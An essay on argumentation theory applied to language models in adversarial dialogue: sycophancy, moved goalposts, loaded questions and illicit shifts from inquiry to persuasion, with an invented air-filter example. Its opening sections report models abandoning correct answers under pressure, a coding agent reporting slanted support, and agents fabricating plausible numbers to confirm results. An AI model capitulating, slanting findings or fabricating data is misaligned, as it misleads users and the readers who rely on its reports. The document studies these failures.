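# Teaching language models to recognise goal-shifting and fallacious persuasion in adversarial dialogue

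## The problem, the basic terms and a sample conversation

A large language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text how to continue a piece of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok use such models to converse with people, who turn to them to look things up, check claims and think questions through. Some of these conversations become arguments, and a person who is arguing can do more than offer reasons. They can repeat a claim until the other side gives in, raise the standard of proof once it has been met, ask a question that assumes the disputed point, or switch from investigating a question together to arguing for one side without saying so. Philosophers have catalogued such moves since Aristotle. Whether their theories can help a language model recognise and deal with these moves is a much newer question. AI developers have mostly taken a different approach,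 training models not to give way when a user pressures them.

### Why it matters

The plainest harm occurs when a model abandons a correct answer for a false one. In November 2026 UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, and University College London presented a report on AI and climate science, for which researchers tested up to 33 models in 13 languages (allAfrica, 2026). *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the models answered 90% of neutral questions correctly. The researchers then argued with 15 of the models. Repeated challenges cut accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points, according to *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (EconoTimes, 2026). In *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, Illingworth (2026) writes that the challenges were plain disagreement, false claims of expertise and made-up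 evidence, and that much of the drop came at the first objection. He also points out that the report gives no results by model for this test. In his own smaller test of 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, only one of the three gave way under pressure.

Models seem to differ a lot. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study of seven models in which a user kept insisting on the same false statement, such as that a square has five sides. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of responses affirmed the statement, and some models went back and forth between accepting and rejecting it. These rates look low next to the climate results, but the two aren't directly comparable, because repeating an absurd claim is weaker pressure than inventing evidence about a technical subject.

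Users may not notice or mind a model's sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which agreeable models made people's attitudes more certain and more extreme. They also rated the agreeable responses as better and were keener to use those models again.

A model can also do harm without getting any fact wrong, if someone uses it to make a one-sided case look impartial. People already ask chatbots to settle disputes. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 posts from spring 2025 in which users of the social network X tagged Grok, a chatbot that anyone can call on in a public thread. Of these posts, 17.8% asked Grok to verify something and another 12.5% were classed as debate, with prompts such as "Who is right?". Most of Grok's replies reached only small audiences, which limits the harm each one can do.

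Research is a more worrying case because readers often see only the conclusion. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents (programs built on language models that write and run code on their own) analyse the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent made twenty runs under each instruction. Given a neutral instruction, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 runs. When told to explore defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis, it declared support in 18 of 20, although its estimates barely changed. The other agent, Codex, went only from 3 to 5. Claude Code was following an open instruction, so there would be deception only if someone presented the verdict as the result of a neutral test. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science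 Findings* (2026) reports a less excusable case, in which prompts pushed two agents to confirm published results, and they abandoned their correct assessment that the analysis could not be completed and fabricated plausible numbers.

### Fallacy, persuasion, adversarial dialogue, sycophancy

As a working definition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* calls a fallacy "an argument that seems to be better than it really is". Philosophers disagree about whether to judge "better" by logic, the strength of the evidence, or the rules of fair discussion. Douglas Walton set five conditions: a fallacy at least purports to be an argument, falls short of some standard of correctness, occurs in a dialogue, looks correct, and seriously gets in the way of the dialogue's goal. If Walton is right, identifying a fallacy requires knowing the purpose of the conversation as well as what was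 said.

Persuasion is the attempt to get someone to accept a claim. It isn't wrong in itself, since good evidence persuades too. Argument theorists also use the word for one type of dialogue. A dialogue type is a kind of conversation with its own starting situation, shared goal and rules. Walton and Erik Krabbe sorted dialogues into six types, which *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) lists as persuasion, negotiation, information-seeking, deliberation, inquiry and eristic dialogue (a quarrel). A persuasion dialogue starts from a conflict of opinion, and each party tries to show that its own view is right. In an inquiry, the parties work together to establish whether something is true or remains unproven, and nobody is presumed to know the answer beforehand (*An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, 2025). In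 both types, the parties build up commitments, which are statements that others can hold them to because of what they have said or conceded, whether or not they believe them.

In an adversarial dialogue, at least one party works against the other's position or against their shared goal. Opposition varies in degree and is often useful. *Elenchus* (2026) describes a system in which a language model plays the sceptic. The model challenges a person's commitments and looks for contradictions among them, but it has no stake in the outcome and its purpose is to help the person reach a defensible position. A user who attacks every step of a model's reasoning may also be improving the answer. Opposition becomes a problem when it succeeds without giving the other party a reason to change position.

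Sycophancy is a model's tendency to side with the user regardless of the evidence. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) single out factual sycophancy, where a model endorses a claim it would otherwise recognise as false because the user appears to support it. Capitulation is when a model drops a correct answer because the user objects without a good reason. If the user has supplied a good reason, changing the answer is a justified revision. Shapira and colleagues distinguish the two by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be true. This seems right, because a model can't know in advance when a reliable source will be wrong or a baseless assertion correct.

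### Two senses of goal-shifting

"Shifting the goal" can mean changing the purpose of a conversation or changing how much proof a claim needs.

A change of purpose is an illicit shift if the parties did not agree to it and it blocks the goal of the original dialogue. Offering a bargain in a dispute about what is true would be an example, because an offer may be appropriate in a negotiation but is not evidence. Walton at one point explained fallacies as shifts of this kind, though he later turned to other explanations. Moving the goalposts means changing the agreed standard of proof after it has been met or failed. The question can stay the same while the evidence needed to settle it keeps getting harder to provide.

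The two can occur separately, but one may cause the other. In the neutral runs of the immigration experiment, half of Claude Code's conclusions quoted a decision rule fixed in advance, such as counting the hypothesis as supported only if at least four of six estimates were negative and statistically significant. When the purpose changed from testing the hypothesis to finding support for it, only 2 of 20 conclusions quoted such a rule. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the agent had mostly stopped stating a standard, and had rarely relaxed one it had stated.

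No published study appears to train or test a model on labelled examples of illicit shifts between kinds of dialogue, so the evidence has to come from related problems, such as loaded questions and sycophancy.

### How developers shape a model's behaviour

Prompting means putting instructions or examples into the text that the model receives. It leaves the model itself unchanged, so an instruction such as "point out when the user changes the standard of proof" can affect the model's replies only while it remains in the conversation.

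The other methods adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In fine-tuning on examples, developers collect inputs with the responses they want, and training makes such responses more likely. In training on preferences, people or other models compare two responses to the same input, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The last two methods overlap because the score can come from a program that predicts human preferences.

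Developers usually start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, then fine-tune it on examples and finally train it on preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) follows five families of published models through these stages, using 13 snapshots, and finds that preference training, which is usually blamed for sycophancy, cannot be the whole cause. The practical difficulty with goal-shifting is that a person or program must tell a justified revision from a capitulation before training can reward one and discourage the other.

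### Recognising, withstanding and responding well

Recognising a bad move, withstanding it and responding well to it are three separate abilities that are easy to confuse. A model recognises a bad move if it can tell that the move is faulty and, preferably, what is wrong with it. It withstands the move if the move doesn't change its answer or conduct. It responds well if it also addresses whatever is legitimate in what the user said, explains the problem where that helps, and changes its answer when there is reason to.

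A model that recognises persuasion may still give in to it. In one of Claude Code's runs under the slanted instruction, the agent acknowledged in its write-up that the conclusion depended on the choice of summary statistic. It then chose the looser statistic, which gave a supportive result, over the test its main analysis called for.

Resistance doesn't guarantee a good response either. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models adopted an answer that a user suggested, and how often they adopted it when the prompt attributed it to a trustworthy source, such as a textbook or an expert. Claude Opus 5 went along with the user 21% of the time and the trustworthy source 27% of the time, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% and 98% of the time. In half of the questions, the model had started out wrong and the suggestion was correct, so rejecting it was a mistake. A test that counted only how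 often models give in to users would rate Opus 5 far above Sonnet 5 and miss its reluctance to accept answers from trustworthy sources.

### A conversation about air filters

An invented conversation puts the main moves side by side.

1. A user asks a model whether new air filters cut sick days in an office, where the yearly total fell from 200 to 190.
2. The user and the model agree to compare a similar office without filters.
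3. Sick days in that office fell from 200 to 188, so the model concludes that the figures show no effect.
4. The user now demands proof that the filters did nothing.
5. The user asks why the filters worked better in winter.
6. For the same report, which is still to go out as "neutral", the user wants favourable findings only.
7. The user openly requests a separate sales text.
8. The user corrects a figure: the office with filters had 140 sick days, not 190.

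Turns 4, 5 and 6 are faulty, but turns 7 and 8 are not. For a model, treating turns 7 and 8 as faulty is as much a failure as giving in at turn 4.

The opening question is innocent, but it invites the common mistake of concluding that the filters caused the drop because the drop came after them. The comparison agreed at turn 2 guards against this. Sick days fell by 12 in the office without filters and by 10 in the office with them, so the filters may have had nothing to do with the drop.

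At turn 4 the user moves the goalposts. After the agreed comparison comes out badly for the filters, the user replaces it with a demand that two offices' figures could never meet. The user also misstates the model's commitment, since "no effect shown" is a weaker claim than "the filters did nothing". A good reply would restate the weaker claim and say what further data would help. If the user had instead objected that two offices are too few and proposed comparing ten, the model should have agreed, because the user would have proposed the change openly and given a reason for it.

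Turn 5 is a loaded question, one whose direct answers all commit the respondent to something not yet accepted. Answering "because people keep the windows shut" or "because the filters were still new" concedes that the filters worked. An assumption built into a question in this way is called its presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example "Are you still a member of the Ku Klux Klan?", where answering either yes or no admits past membership. Some philosophers deny that this is a fallacy because a question isn't an argument. Either way, the model should say that nothing so far shows the filters working in any season.

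Turn 6 is an illicit shift from inquiry to persuasion because the resulting report would still be presented as inquiry. Every sentence in it could be true, so checking its facts one by one would not expose the problem. Turn 7 is also a request for persuasion, but an open one, for a separate document that readers will recognise as a sales text. The model can write that text as long as it doesn't claim that the comparison favoured the filters.

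The correction at turn 8 changes that comparison. Sick days now fell by 60 in the office with filters and by 12 in the other, which counts in the filters' favour by the standard both parties accepted at turn 2. The user also supplied the original figure of 190, so the corrected one deserves the same trust. The model might ask where the error came from, but it should revise its answer and add that one pair of offices is weak evidence. The correction also removes part of the fault in turn 5, because there is now some reason to think the filters worked, but not yet any to think they worked better in winter.

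There are four competing views on what would help a model through such a conversation. Walton and Krabbe's theory suggests judging each move by the kind of dialogue it belongs to, which would require the model to track what the parties have agreed they are doing. A second approach, also Walton's, is to identify the common pattern an argument follows, such as an appeal to expert opinion, and ask a set of critical questions about the argument. Many AI developers instead train the model directly to keep its correct answers under pressure, without using the theory of argument. The fourth view is that the same standards should apply to every kind of dialogue. Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst proposed judging all arguments by one general set of rules for reasonable discussion, while Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argue for judging them by how probable the evidence makes the claim.

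## Judging a move by the kind of dialogue it belongs to

A union leader who warns an employer that the workers will strike without a pay rise is making a threat, which is normal in a wage negotiation. A professor who tells a student to stop arguing against free will or fail the course is also making a threat, but it is out of place in a seminar. Both speakers are saying "do this, or I will do something you won't like". Walton uses cases like these in *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences* to argue that the form of an argument can't settle whether it is a fallacy. The negotiators want a deal, so what each side will do without one is relevant to which deal the other should accept. The seminar is about whether people have free will, and the threat of a failing grade is not relevant to that question.

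Walton and Krabbe think the same is true of many moves. Personal attacks are normal in a quarrel but derail a debate. Walton and Macagno (2007), in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity*, add that a circular answer may be acceptable when someone is only passing on information, but begs the question when they are trying to prove a point. If this is right, a program that looks only at the wording of an argument is bound to make mistakes, because it will either accept the threat in both settings or reject it in both, and be wrong in one of them.

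Walton's best example is an argument about the war of 1848 between the United States and Mexico. The speaker says that the United States had justice on its side, and that questioning this is unpatriotic and comforts the enemy. The appeal to patriotism is a respectable reason not to raise the matter in public during a war, but it is worthless as a reason to think the United States was in the right. One could describe the fault without mentioning dialogue types, by saying that the speaker argued for the wrong conclusion. Walton accepts that description, but replies that a critic can only know which conclusion the speaker was supposed to argue for by knowing the purpose of the discussion. That seems a good reply, although he admits that the example contains very little evidence of that purpose.

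### The six types

This table follows the one in Walton and Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), which Walton and Macagno reprint.

| Type | Starting situation | Shared goal | Each party's aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by talking | Persuade the other party |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer | Gain knowledge and agree on it | Find a proof or destroy one |
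| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | Make a deal | Get the best out of it for oneself |
| Information-seeking | One party lacks information | Spread knowledge and reveal positions | Gain, pass on, show or hide knowledge |
| Deliberation | A need to act | Reach a decision | Influence the outcome |
| Eristic (a quarrel) | Conflict and antagonism | Reach a provisional accommodation | Strike at the other party and win in the eyes of onlookers |

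The list of six dialogue types has a systematic basis. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (Aberdein, 2020) reproduces a grid in which Walton and Krabbe combined three starting situations with three goals. The situations are a conflict, an open problem, and knowledge that one party has and the other lacks. The goals are a stable resolution, a practical settlement and a provisional accommodation. Three of the nine combinations make no sense. For instance, two people facing an open problem with no prior positions have nothing to quarrel about. The other six combinations are the six dialogue types.

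Real conversations often mix types of dialogue. Walton and Krabbe treated a debate as part persuasion and part quarrel, and thought a committee meeting could contain all six types. Peter McBurney and Simon Parsons later added a seventh, discovery, in which the question emerges only as people talk. Each type describes how a conversation with a certain goal ought to go, so people who negotiate badly don't refute the model of negotiation.

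### Inquiry and persuasion

The air-filter conversation begins as an inquiry and drifts towards persuasion, so the difference between these two types of dialogue matters most here. In *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, Walton explains much of this difference through the burden of proof, which has three parts: the participants, the statement that someone has to prove or cast into doubt, and the standard of proof. In both types, the parties set all three at the opening stage and use them at the closing stage to decide whether anyone has succeeded.

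In a persuasion dialogue, each party argues for its own thesis from premises that the other accepts. The burden of proof may fall on one party or both, and a party may present only the evidence that helps its case. In an inquiry, the participants take no sides and gather all the evidence they can.

The standard of proof is usually higher in an inquiry, because the participants want to settle the question permanently. Comparing two offices was therefore a weak standard for an inquiry from the start, and Walton's account would support a user who made this objection at turn 2.

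The two types also differ in how freely a party may withdraw a claim. In persuasion, a party may normally withdraw a claim, and must do so if the other side has shown it to be false. In an ideal inquiry, once the participants have accepted a statement, it stays accepted until the end, because later steps build on it. Walton calls this property cumulativeness.

Strict cumulativeness would wrongly block the user's correction at turn 8, where the number of sick days changes from 190 to 140, because the participants had already accepted 190. Walton treats strict cumulativeness as one end of a spectrum and doubts that it fits real inquiries. Even Black and Hunter, who designed an inquiry system for medical settings in which participants' beliefs stay fixed, wanted to extend the system to cases where someone has a reason to drop a belief. A sensible rule for a model would let either party withdraw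 a statement for a reason, and then require rechecking every conclusion that rested on it.

### Shifts between dialogues

A dialectical shift is a change from one type of dialogue to another during a conversation. Walton and Macagno call a shift sudden if the parties close one dialogue and open an unrelated one, as when negotiators finish their business and then argue about football in a bar. In a gradual shift, the new dialogue grows out of the old one. People deciding whether to build a nuclear reactor, for instance, may start asking experts whether reactors are safe.

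A second dialogue is embedded in the first when it serves the first one's goal. In one of their examples, a builder wants a house's foundations to be two feet deep and the owner wants five. The builder says that he gave way over the roof, so now it is the owner's turn. The owner declines to trade and asks what the building regulations require and how deep the neighbours' foundations are. The negotiation has paused for some information-seeking, and it can resume once they have the answers.

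A shift is licit if the second dialogue is embedded in this way or if both parties agree on a new goal. Walton's example of an illicit shift is a finance minister who is supposed to be defending a tax exemption but instead bargains with his critics. He offers not to oppose a bill that would benefit them if they stop pressing for penalties.

A dialogue can legitimately move from inquiry to persuasion. In Krabbe's account, which Aberdein draws on, mathematicians may look for a proof together, which is inquiry. One of them then tries to convince the others that a proof works, which is persuasion embedded in the inquiry, and the proof is more trustworthy if it survives their doubts. Aberdein writes that shifts become troublesome especially when a participant fails to notice them and tactics that suited the old dialogue carry over into the new one. It can do as much damage when a reader thinks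 an inquiry is still going on and gives a one-sided case more trust than it deserves.

Walton judges shifts by working backwards from the suspicious move. His procedure comes down to four steps:

1. Identify the original dialogue from what the parties said earlier.
2. Identify the dialogue in which the new move would make sense.
3. Ask whether the parties agreed to the change, or whether some rule allowed it.
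4. Ask whether the new dialogue helps the original one towards its goal or blocks it.

He lists eight features of his examples, but some apply only to the fallacy he was studying, that of using bad consequences as evidence that a claim is false.

At turn 6 the user asks for only favourable findings in a report that will still be labelled "neutral". The dialogue began as an inquiry, since the user asked an open question at turn 1 and agreed at turn 2 how to answer it. A request for one-sided evidence makes sense only in persuasion. It also blocks the goal of the inquiry, because the report would leave out the comparison that showed no effect.

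The third step is harder. The user made the request openly, so if the model says yes, both parties to the conversation have agreed, but the readers have not. Walton's test therefore flags turn 6 only if the readers count as a party, which his theory allows. *Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton's Pragmatic Theory* (Macagno, 2008) describes slanted news reports as persuasion presented as information-seeking, and there too the audience is the party that never agreed.

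Turn 7, the request for a separate sales text, passes. It also starts a persuasion dialogue, but it leaves the neutral report unchanged, and everyone concerned can see the sudden shift to a new goal.

### Commitment stores and loaded questions

Walton's test requires a record of what the parties have agreed. Charles Hamblin's book *Fallacies* (1970) supplied one, the commitment store, which lists the statements that a participant has gone on record as accepting. As Macagno explains, Hamblin described conversations as games in which players make statements, ask questions, demand reasons or declare that they are not committed to something. Rules determine how each move affects the stores. A store may contain contradictions, but the other player can challenge them.

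Commitments don't depend on belief, so we can hold a language model to what it wrote earlier in the dialogue without first settling what it believes, or whether it believes anything.

In Hamblin's game, however, a player could answer "no commitment" to every question and never have to defend anything, as Walton (1993) notes in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*. Walton closed this loophole by dividing each player's commitment store in two. The light side holds what the player has openly accepted. The dark side holds commitments that are only partly apparent, though the other party can often guess them from what the player has said and done. In one of his examples, a man lectures his wife on putting family before work, then wants to stay in a business meeting when their sick daughter needs collecting. His wife can fairly ask whether he is committed to family or to work.

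Under Walton's rule, when a player says "no commitment" to a statement on the dark side of their own commitment store, the statement moves to the light side. The opponent can then use it as a premise, and the player may not be able to withdraw it at once. This works in a game, where the dark side is a definite list. In conversation, a model has to guess what is on the list and may end up attacking a position the user never held. Walton suggests asking the other party whether they hold the commitment, which looks like the right default for a model.

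Commitment stores make the treatment of loaded questions fairly precise. "Have you stopped cheating on your income tax returns?" is a textbook fallacy, but it is a reasonable question if the respondent has already admitted, under cross-examination, that she used to cheat. If she has admitted nothing, she can reply that the questioner should first ask whether she ever cheated. Whether the question is fallacious therefore depends on the record of what she has conceded, not on its wording or the truth about her taxes.

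In Macagno's account, the assumption enters her commitment store as soon as someone asks the question, whereas Walton adds it only when she answers yes without qualification. If she then declares that she is not committed to it, Macagno's account treats the assumption as openly the questioner's own, and the questioner has to support it.

Walton's version is safer for a model, because otherwise a user could add commitments to the model's store just by asking questions. It should be amended to count "no" as a concession too, since "no, I haven't stopped" concedes as much as "yes". Macagno's account of the reply is still useful. If the model replies at turn 5 that it hasn't accepted that the filters worked, the user has to support the claim that they did.

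### An account of moved goalposts

The following account of moved goalposts extends Walton's theory. He does not give one in his papers on burden of proof and dialectical shifts, but he supplies the concepts needed for it.

When the parties agree on a standard of proof, a statement such as "a comparison with a similar office will settle this" goes into both parties' commitment stores like any other. Once they have measured the evidence against that standard, a party moves the goalposts if it relies on a different standard to treat the question as still open, or as settled the other way, without openly withdrawing the old standard and giving a reason.

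On this account, changing a standard is not a fault in itself. The user could fairly have proposed comparing ten offices because two are too few. The earlier result should stay on the record, so that the model's replies can still include the finding that the first comparison showed no effect.

People who dislike a result can invent a reason to reject it, so the reason needs checking too. One check is whether it would still apply if the result had gone the other way. The objection that two offices are too few would still apply, but "That office doesn't count, because its sick days fell too much" would not apply if sick days had risen.

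The user's actual demand at turn 4, for proof that the filters did nothing, changes all three parts of the burden of proof. The model now carries alone a burden that both parties had shared. It has to prove that the filters had no effect at all, whereas the statement at issue had been that they cut sick days. The standard of proof has risen from a comparison of two offices to something close to certainty.

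A legal case that Macagno takes from Walton shows why it matters who carries the burden of proof. A customer who had lost her receipt sought compensation for a dress she said she had left at a dry cleaner's. The cleaner's books had no record of it, and the judge ruled against her because she had to prove the delivery. It would have been a fallacy for her to argue that she must have delivered the dress because the cleaner couldn't prove otherwise. The user at turn 4 invites the same inference about the filters.

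The account works only if somebody has stated a standard. In the immigration experiment, Claude Code mostly stopped stating decision rules once instructed to look for support, so there was usually no rule to hold it to. The remedy is to state the standard before looking at the evidence, as the user and the model did at turn 2.

### Prakken's rules for persuasion

In 2006 Henry Prakken published a formal framework for persuasion dialogues that specifies which replies each move allows. The version below comes from *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, which adapts his rules for debates involving language models. P stands for any statement and S for a set of reasons.

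| Move | Meaning | Permitted replies | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim P | P is true | Why P; claim not-P; concede P; question P | Adds P |
| Why P | Give me reasons for P | P since S; claim S; retract P | None |
| P since S | P is true for reasons S | Why, concede or question any reason in S | Adds the reasons |
| Concede P | I accept P | None | Adds P |
| Retract P | I withdraw P | None | Removes P |
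| Question P | Where do you stand on P? | Claim P; claim not-P; retract P | None |

A party loses by conceding the opponent's first claim or retracting its own. A party doesn't have to reply immediately, so it can return to an earlier move. "Retracting" a statement one never accepted means declaring that one isn't committed to it.

These rules need an adjustment to fit the air-filter conversation, which starts as an inquiry. The rule about losing treats each party's first claim as the thesis in dispute. The user's first claim, at turn 1, was only that sick days fell from 200 to 190, so the model would lose the argument by accepting that claim. Without that rule, and assuming the user proposed the comparison, turns 2 to 5 go as follows.

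| Turn | Moves | User's store afterwards | Model's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | User claims that a similar office is the right test; model concedes it | Fall of 10 with filters; the test | The test |
| 3 | Model concedes the user's figure, then claims a fall of 12 without filters and "no effect shown" | Fall of 10 with filters; the test | The test; fall of 10 with filters; fall of 12 without; no effect shown |
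| 4 | User asks why the filters did nothing | Same as after turn 3 | Same as after turn 3 |
| 5 | User asks why the filters worked better in winter | Same as after turn 3 | Same as after turn 3 |

Turn 3 looks like a "since" move, but the adaptation reserves that label for answers to a challenge, and nobody had yet challenged anything.

Turns 4 and 5 break the rules. A "why" has to follow a claim or reason the other party has put forward, and the model never claimed that the filters did nothing or that they worked better in winter. At turn 4, the model can declare that it isn't committed to the stronger claim and repeat the one it did make. The test is also still in the user's store, so the model can ask whether the user is withdrawing it.

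If the user had asked "why do you say there's no effect?", the move would have been permitted. The model would have answered with the test and the two figures. The user could then have disputed the new figure, but they could not have disputed the test without retracting something they had already accepted, which would have made the goal-shifting obvious.

Turn 5 shows a weakness in the rules for updating the store. If the model replies that people keep the windows shut in winter, the rule for "since" would add only that reason, presumably because the statement it supports should already be there. The store would then contain a harmless remark about windows but not the admission that the filters worked. To catch loaded questions, a system would have to extract each question's presuppositions and check them against the store before replying.

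The rules leave a larger gap by allowing capitulation. "Retract" is always a permitted reply to "why", so a model that drops a correct answer as soon as a user says "why?" has followed the rules. Walton's definition of rational persuasion is stricter. One party rationally persuades another of a claim if the second didn't accept it before, the first presents an argument for it, the second accepts every premise, and the argument is valid by the criteria they set at the opening. The second party then has to accept the claim unless it can produce further arguments against it.

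A user who only repeats a claim has given no argument for it, so the model has no obligation to give way. A designer could add a rule that the model retracts only when the user gives an argument or the model finds a mistake of its own. The model would still have to judge whether the argument is good, which is the difficult part.

### Control layers and what a model would have to track

Prakken's six moves all belong to a single persuasion dialogue. None of them proposes a change to another kind of dialogue, so the rules can't deal with turns 6 and 7. A control layer handles these turns with further rules about when participants may move from one dialogue to another and how they return.

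Simon Wells and Chris Reed designed rules of this kind in 2006 for the shift from persuasion to negotiation. As Walton describes them, a party that wants to start bargaining must ask, and the other party may agree or carry on with the current dialogue. The party asking must also have defended its own thesis first, so it can't do as the finance minister did and use an offer to escape a burden of proof. Bargaining is meant for cases where both sides have argued properly and are stuck.

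Walton describes a similar rule in a formal model of deliberation. A participant who has to justify a statement must either retract it or enter an embedded persuasion dialogue to defend it. Walton sees no reason why Wells and Reed's approach couldn't cover other shifts, although the conditions would have to vary. A user in an inquiry has no thesis, so requiring them to defend one before asking for a sales text would be pointless.

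When a move doesn't fit the current dialogue, a control layer might have the language model look for a type of dialogue that the move does fit. If the user hasn't clearly asked to switch, the model would ask whether they want to. It would then check that the original goal could still be met after the switch, counting anyone who will rely on the result as a party. If the user wants to switch and the goal could still be met, the model would set the first dialogue aside, open the second with its own goal and rules, and return to the first when the second is finished.

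At turn 6 the model would ask whether the report is still meant to be neutral. If the user agrees to present it as advocacy instead, the request becomes much like the one at turn 7. If not, the model should refuse to leave out the comparison.

The model also has to decide which commitments carry over from one kind of dialogue to another. "No effect shown" should still bind it while it writes the sales text. But Walton points out that a commitment in a negotiation is a concession of goods or services, not an assertion that something is true. If a user says "I'll accept your figure if you drop the caveat", the model shouldn't record the figure as something the user has admitted.

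To judge moves this way, the model has to track the current type of dialogue, any dialogue set aside for it, and the goal of each. It also has to track the question at issue, the standard of proof and who has to meet it. For each party, it needs a record of commitments that separates explicit ones from inferred ones and assertions from offers, along with a list of unanswered challenges.

The adaptation of Prakken's system does part of this with separate calls to a language model. One call labels each sentence as one of the six moves after reading the two preceding turns. Other calls check whether a statement is already in the store, or whether a sentence concedes or retracts something. The labelling is crude in places. It treats any sentence containing "why" as a demand for justification, although the user at turn 5 is asking for an explanation. An early mistake could also corrupt every later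 entry that depends on it.

Identifying the type of dialogue is difficult even for people. Walton discusses debate topics such as whether colleges should ban fraternities. A debate on this topic looks like deliberation because it concerns what to do, but the debaters have no power to ban anything and are trying to persuade each other. He also describes a group of academics planning dinner who often shifted between deliberating about where to eat and arguing over how far away a restaurant was.

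A model needs to know more than the type of dialogue to judge a move. Walton and Macagno concede that types alone can't separate licit shifts from illicit ones, and that the speakers' roles, the institution's rules and what the parties already take for granted also matter. Macagno observes that a mother can threaten to take away video games until the homework is done, but a teacher can't. Even the professor's threat becomes defensible if the student keeps relying on a claim that the course has already shown to be false.

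The theorists don't always agree about which arguments a type of dialogue allows. Walton and Macagno write that in most deliberations it is a fallacy to argue that something is true because nobody has shown it to be false. A year later, Macagno counted deliberation among the dialogues where arguing from a lack of evidence can be reasonable, for instance when someone has to decide whether there is a skunk in a cabin. Critics of the theory would rather drop the types. A model that uses them will have to treat its label for a conversation as a guess, and check with the user when a lot depends on that label.

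## Testing an argument with critical questions

In Walton's other method, a model takes one argument at a time and asks critical questions about it, which cover the ways that arguments of the same pattern tend to go wrong. The model doesn't have to work out what kind of conversation it is in. The patterns are called argumentation schemes, and they include arguments from analogy, from example, from popular opinion and from the consequences of an action. Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno collected more than 60 of them in *Argumentation Schemes* (2008), which Lumer (2022) calls the standard exposition of the approach.

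Logic textbooks used to treat several of these patterns as fallacies. Walton explains in *On a razor's edge* that this changed for appeals to experts once researchers looked at many real examples. Most people have to rely on doctors and scientists, and many of these appeals turned out to be reasonable, though open to challenge. The problem then was how to tell the reasonable ones from the fallacious ones.

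### Appeal to expert opinion

The scheme has two premises and a conclusion:

- E is an expert in a subject that includes statement A.
- E asserts that A is true.
- Therefore, A may provisionally be taken as true.

Suppose the user in the air-filter conversation cites an engineer who tests filters at an independent laboratory. The user could rely on the engineer's word to argue that the filters catch most fine particles, or to argue that they cut sick days. The table gives invented answers to Walton's six critical questions for each argument.

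| Critical question | "They catch most particles" | "They cut sick days" |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise: how credible is E as an expert? | She has tested filters for ten years | The same |
| Field: is E an expert in the field that A is in? | Yes | No, she doesn't study illness |
| Opinion: what did E assert that implies A? | Her report gives a figure | She wrote that cleaner air "might help" |
| Trustworthiness: is E personally reliable? | She has no stake in sales | The same |
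| Consistency: does A fit what other experts assert? | Other laboratories found similar figures | The user doesn't know |
| Evidence: does E's assertion rest on evidence? | She counted particles on both sides of the filter | Her tests didn't measure illness |

The first argument is sound by this test. The second is fallacious because it uses the engineer's authority in one field to support a claim in another, which makes it look stronger than it is. The user could make it worse by asking what a chatbot could possibly know that an engineer doesn't. Walton warns about this tactic, which works because people defer to experts and anyone who questions one looks presumptuous.

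### Provisional conclusions and the burden of proof

Even the first argument could fail later without either premise being false. If the engineer's particle counter turns out to be faulty, she is still an expert and still made the statement, but it is no longer a good reason to believe that the filters work. Critical questions are mostly used to look for this kind of information, which the philosopher John Pollock called an undercutter. An undercutter breaks the link between the reason and the conclusion, whereas a rebutter is a reason to think the conclusion false, such as a second test in which the particles pass straight through the filters.

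Godden and Walton (2007), in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*, describe how critical questions affect the burden of proof. An argument that fits a scheme creates a presumption in favour of its conclusion, so the other party has to accept it for now or object. Asking a critical question suspends the presumption, and whoever made the argument then has to answer. If the user can't say why a filter engineer would know about sick days, the appeal to her no longer supports the claim. The claim may still be true, so the model should say that it is still waiting for a reason, not that the user is wrong. If the user replies that the engineer also ran a study of absence in forty offices, the presumption returns.

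Passing all six questions doesn't prove the conclusion either. Godden and Walton regard each question as a condition that the argument must meet, but the list covers only the common ways such an argument fails. *The assessment of argumentation from expert opinion* (2011) calls Walton's questions for this scheme useful but "fairly unsystematic".

If asking a critical question were always enough to defeat an argument, a user could defeat any argument by asking one question after another. The philosopher Robert Pinto has objected that critical questions don't always shift the burden of proof. Carneades, a computer system that Walton uses in *On a razor's edge* to evaluate arguments, handles this sensibly by dividing the points that critical questions raise into assumptions and exceptions. An assumption needs support as soon as someone questions it, but an exception counts against an argument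 only once there is evidence for it. An expert's dishonesty is an exception, so a user who asks "how do you know your source isn't lying?" has to give some reason for suspicion before the question counts against the model's argument.

Moti Mizrahi goes further than Pinto and argues that appeals to experts are weak even when their premises are true, citing evidence that experts do only slightly better than chance. Walton objects that Mizrahi reduces the scheme to "E says A, therefore A" and leaves out everything the critical questions check. That objection is fair, but the scheme still doesn't specify how much confidence an appeal deserves after it passes the critical questions.

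### Systems that answer the questions

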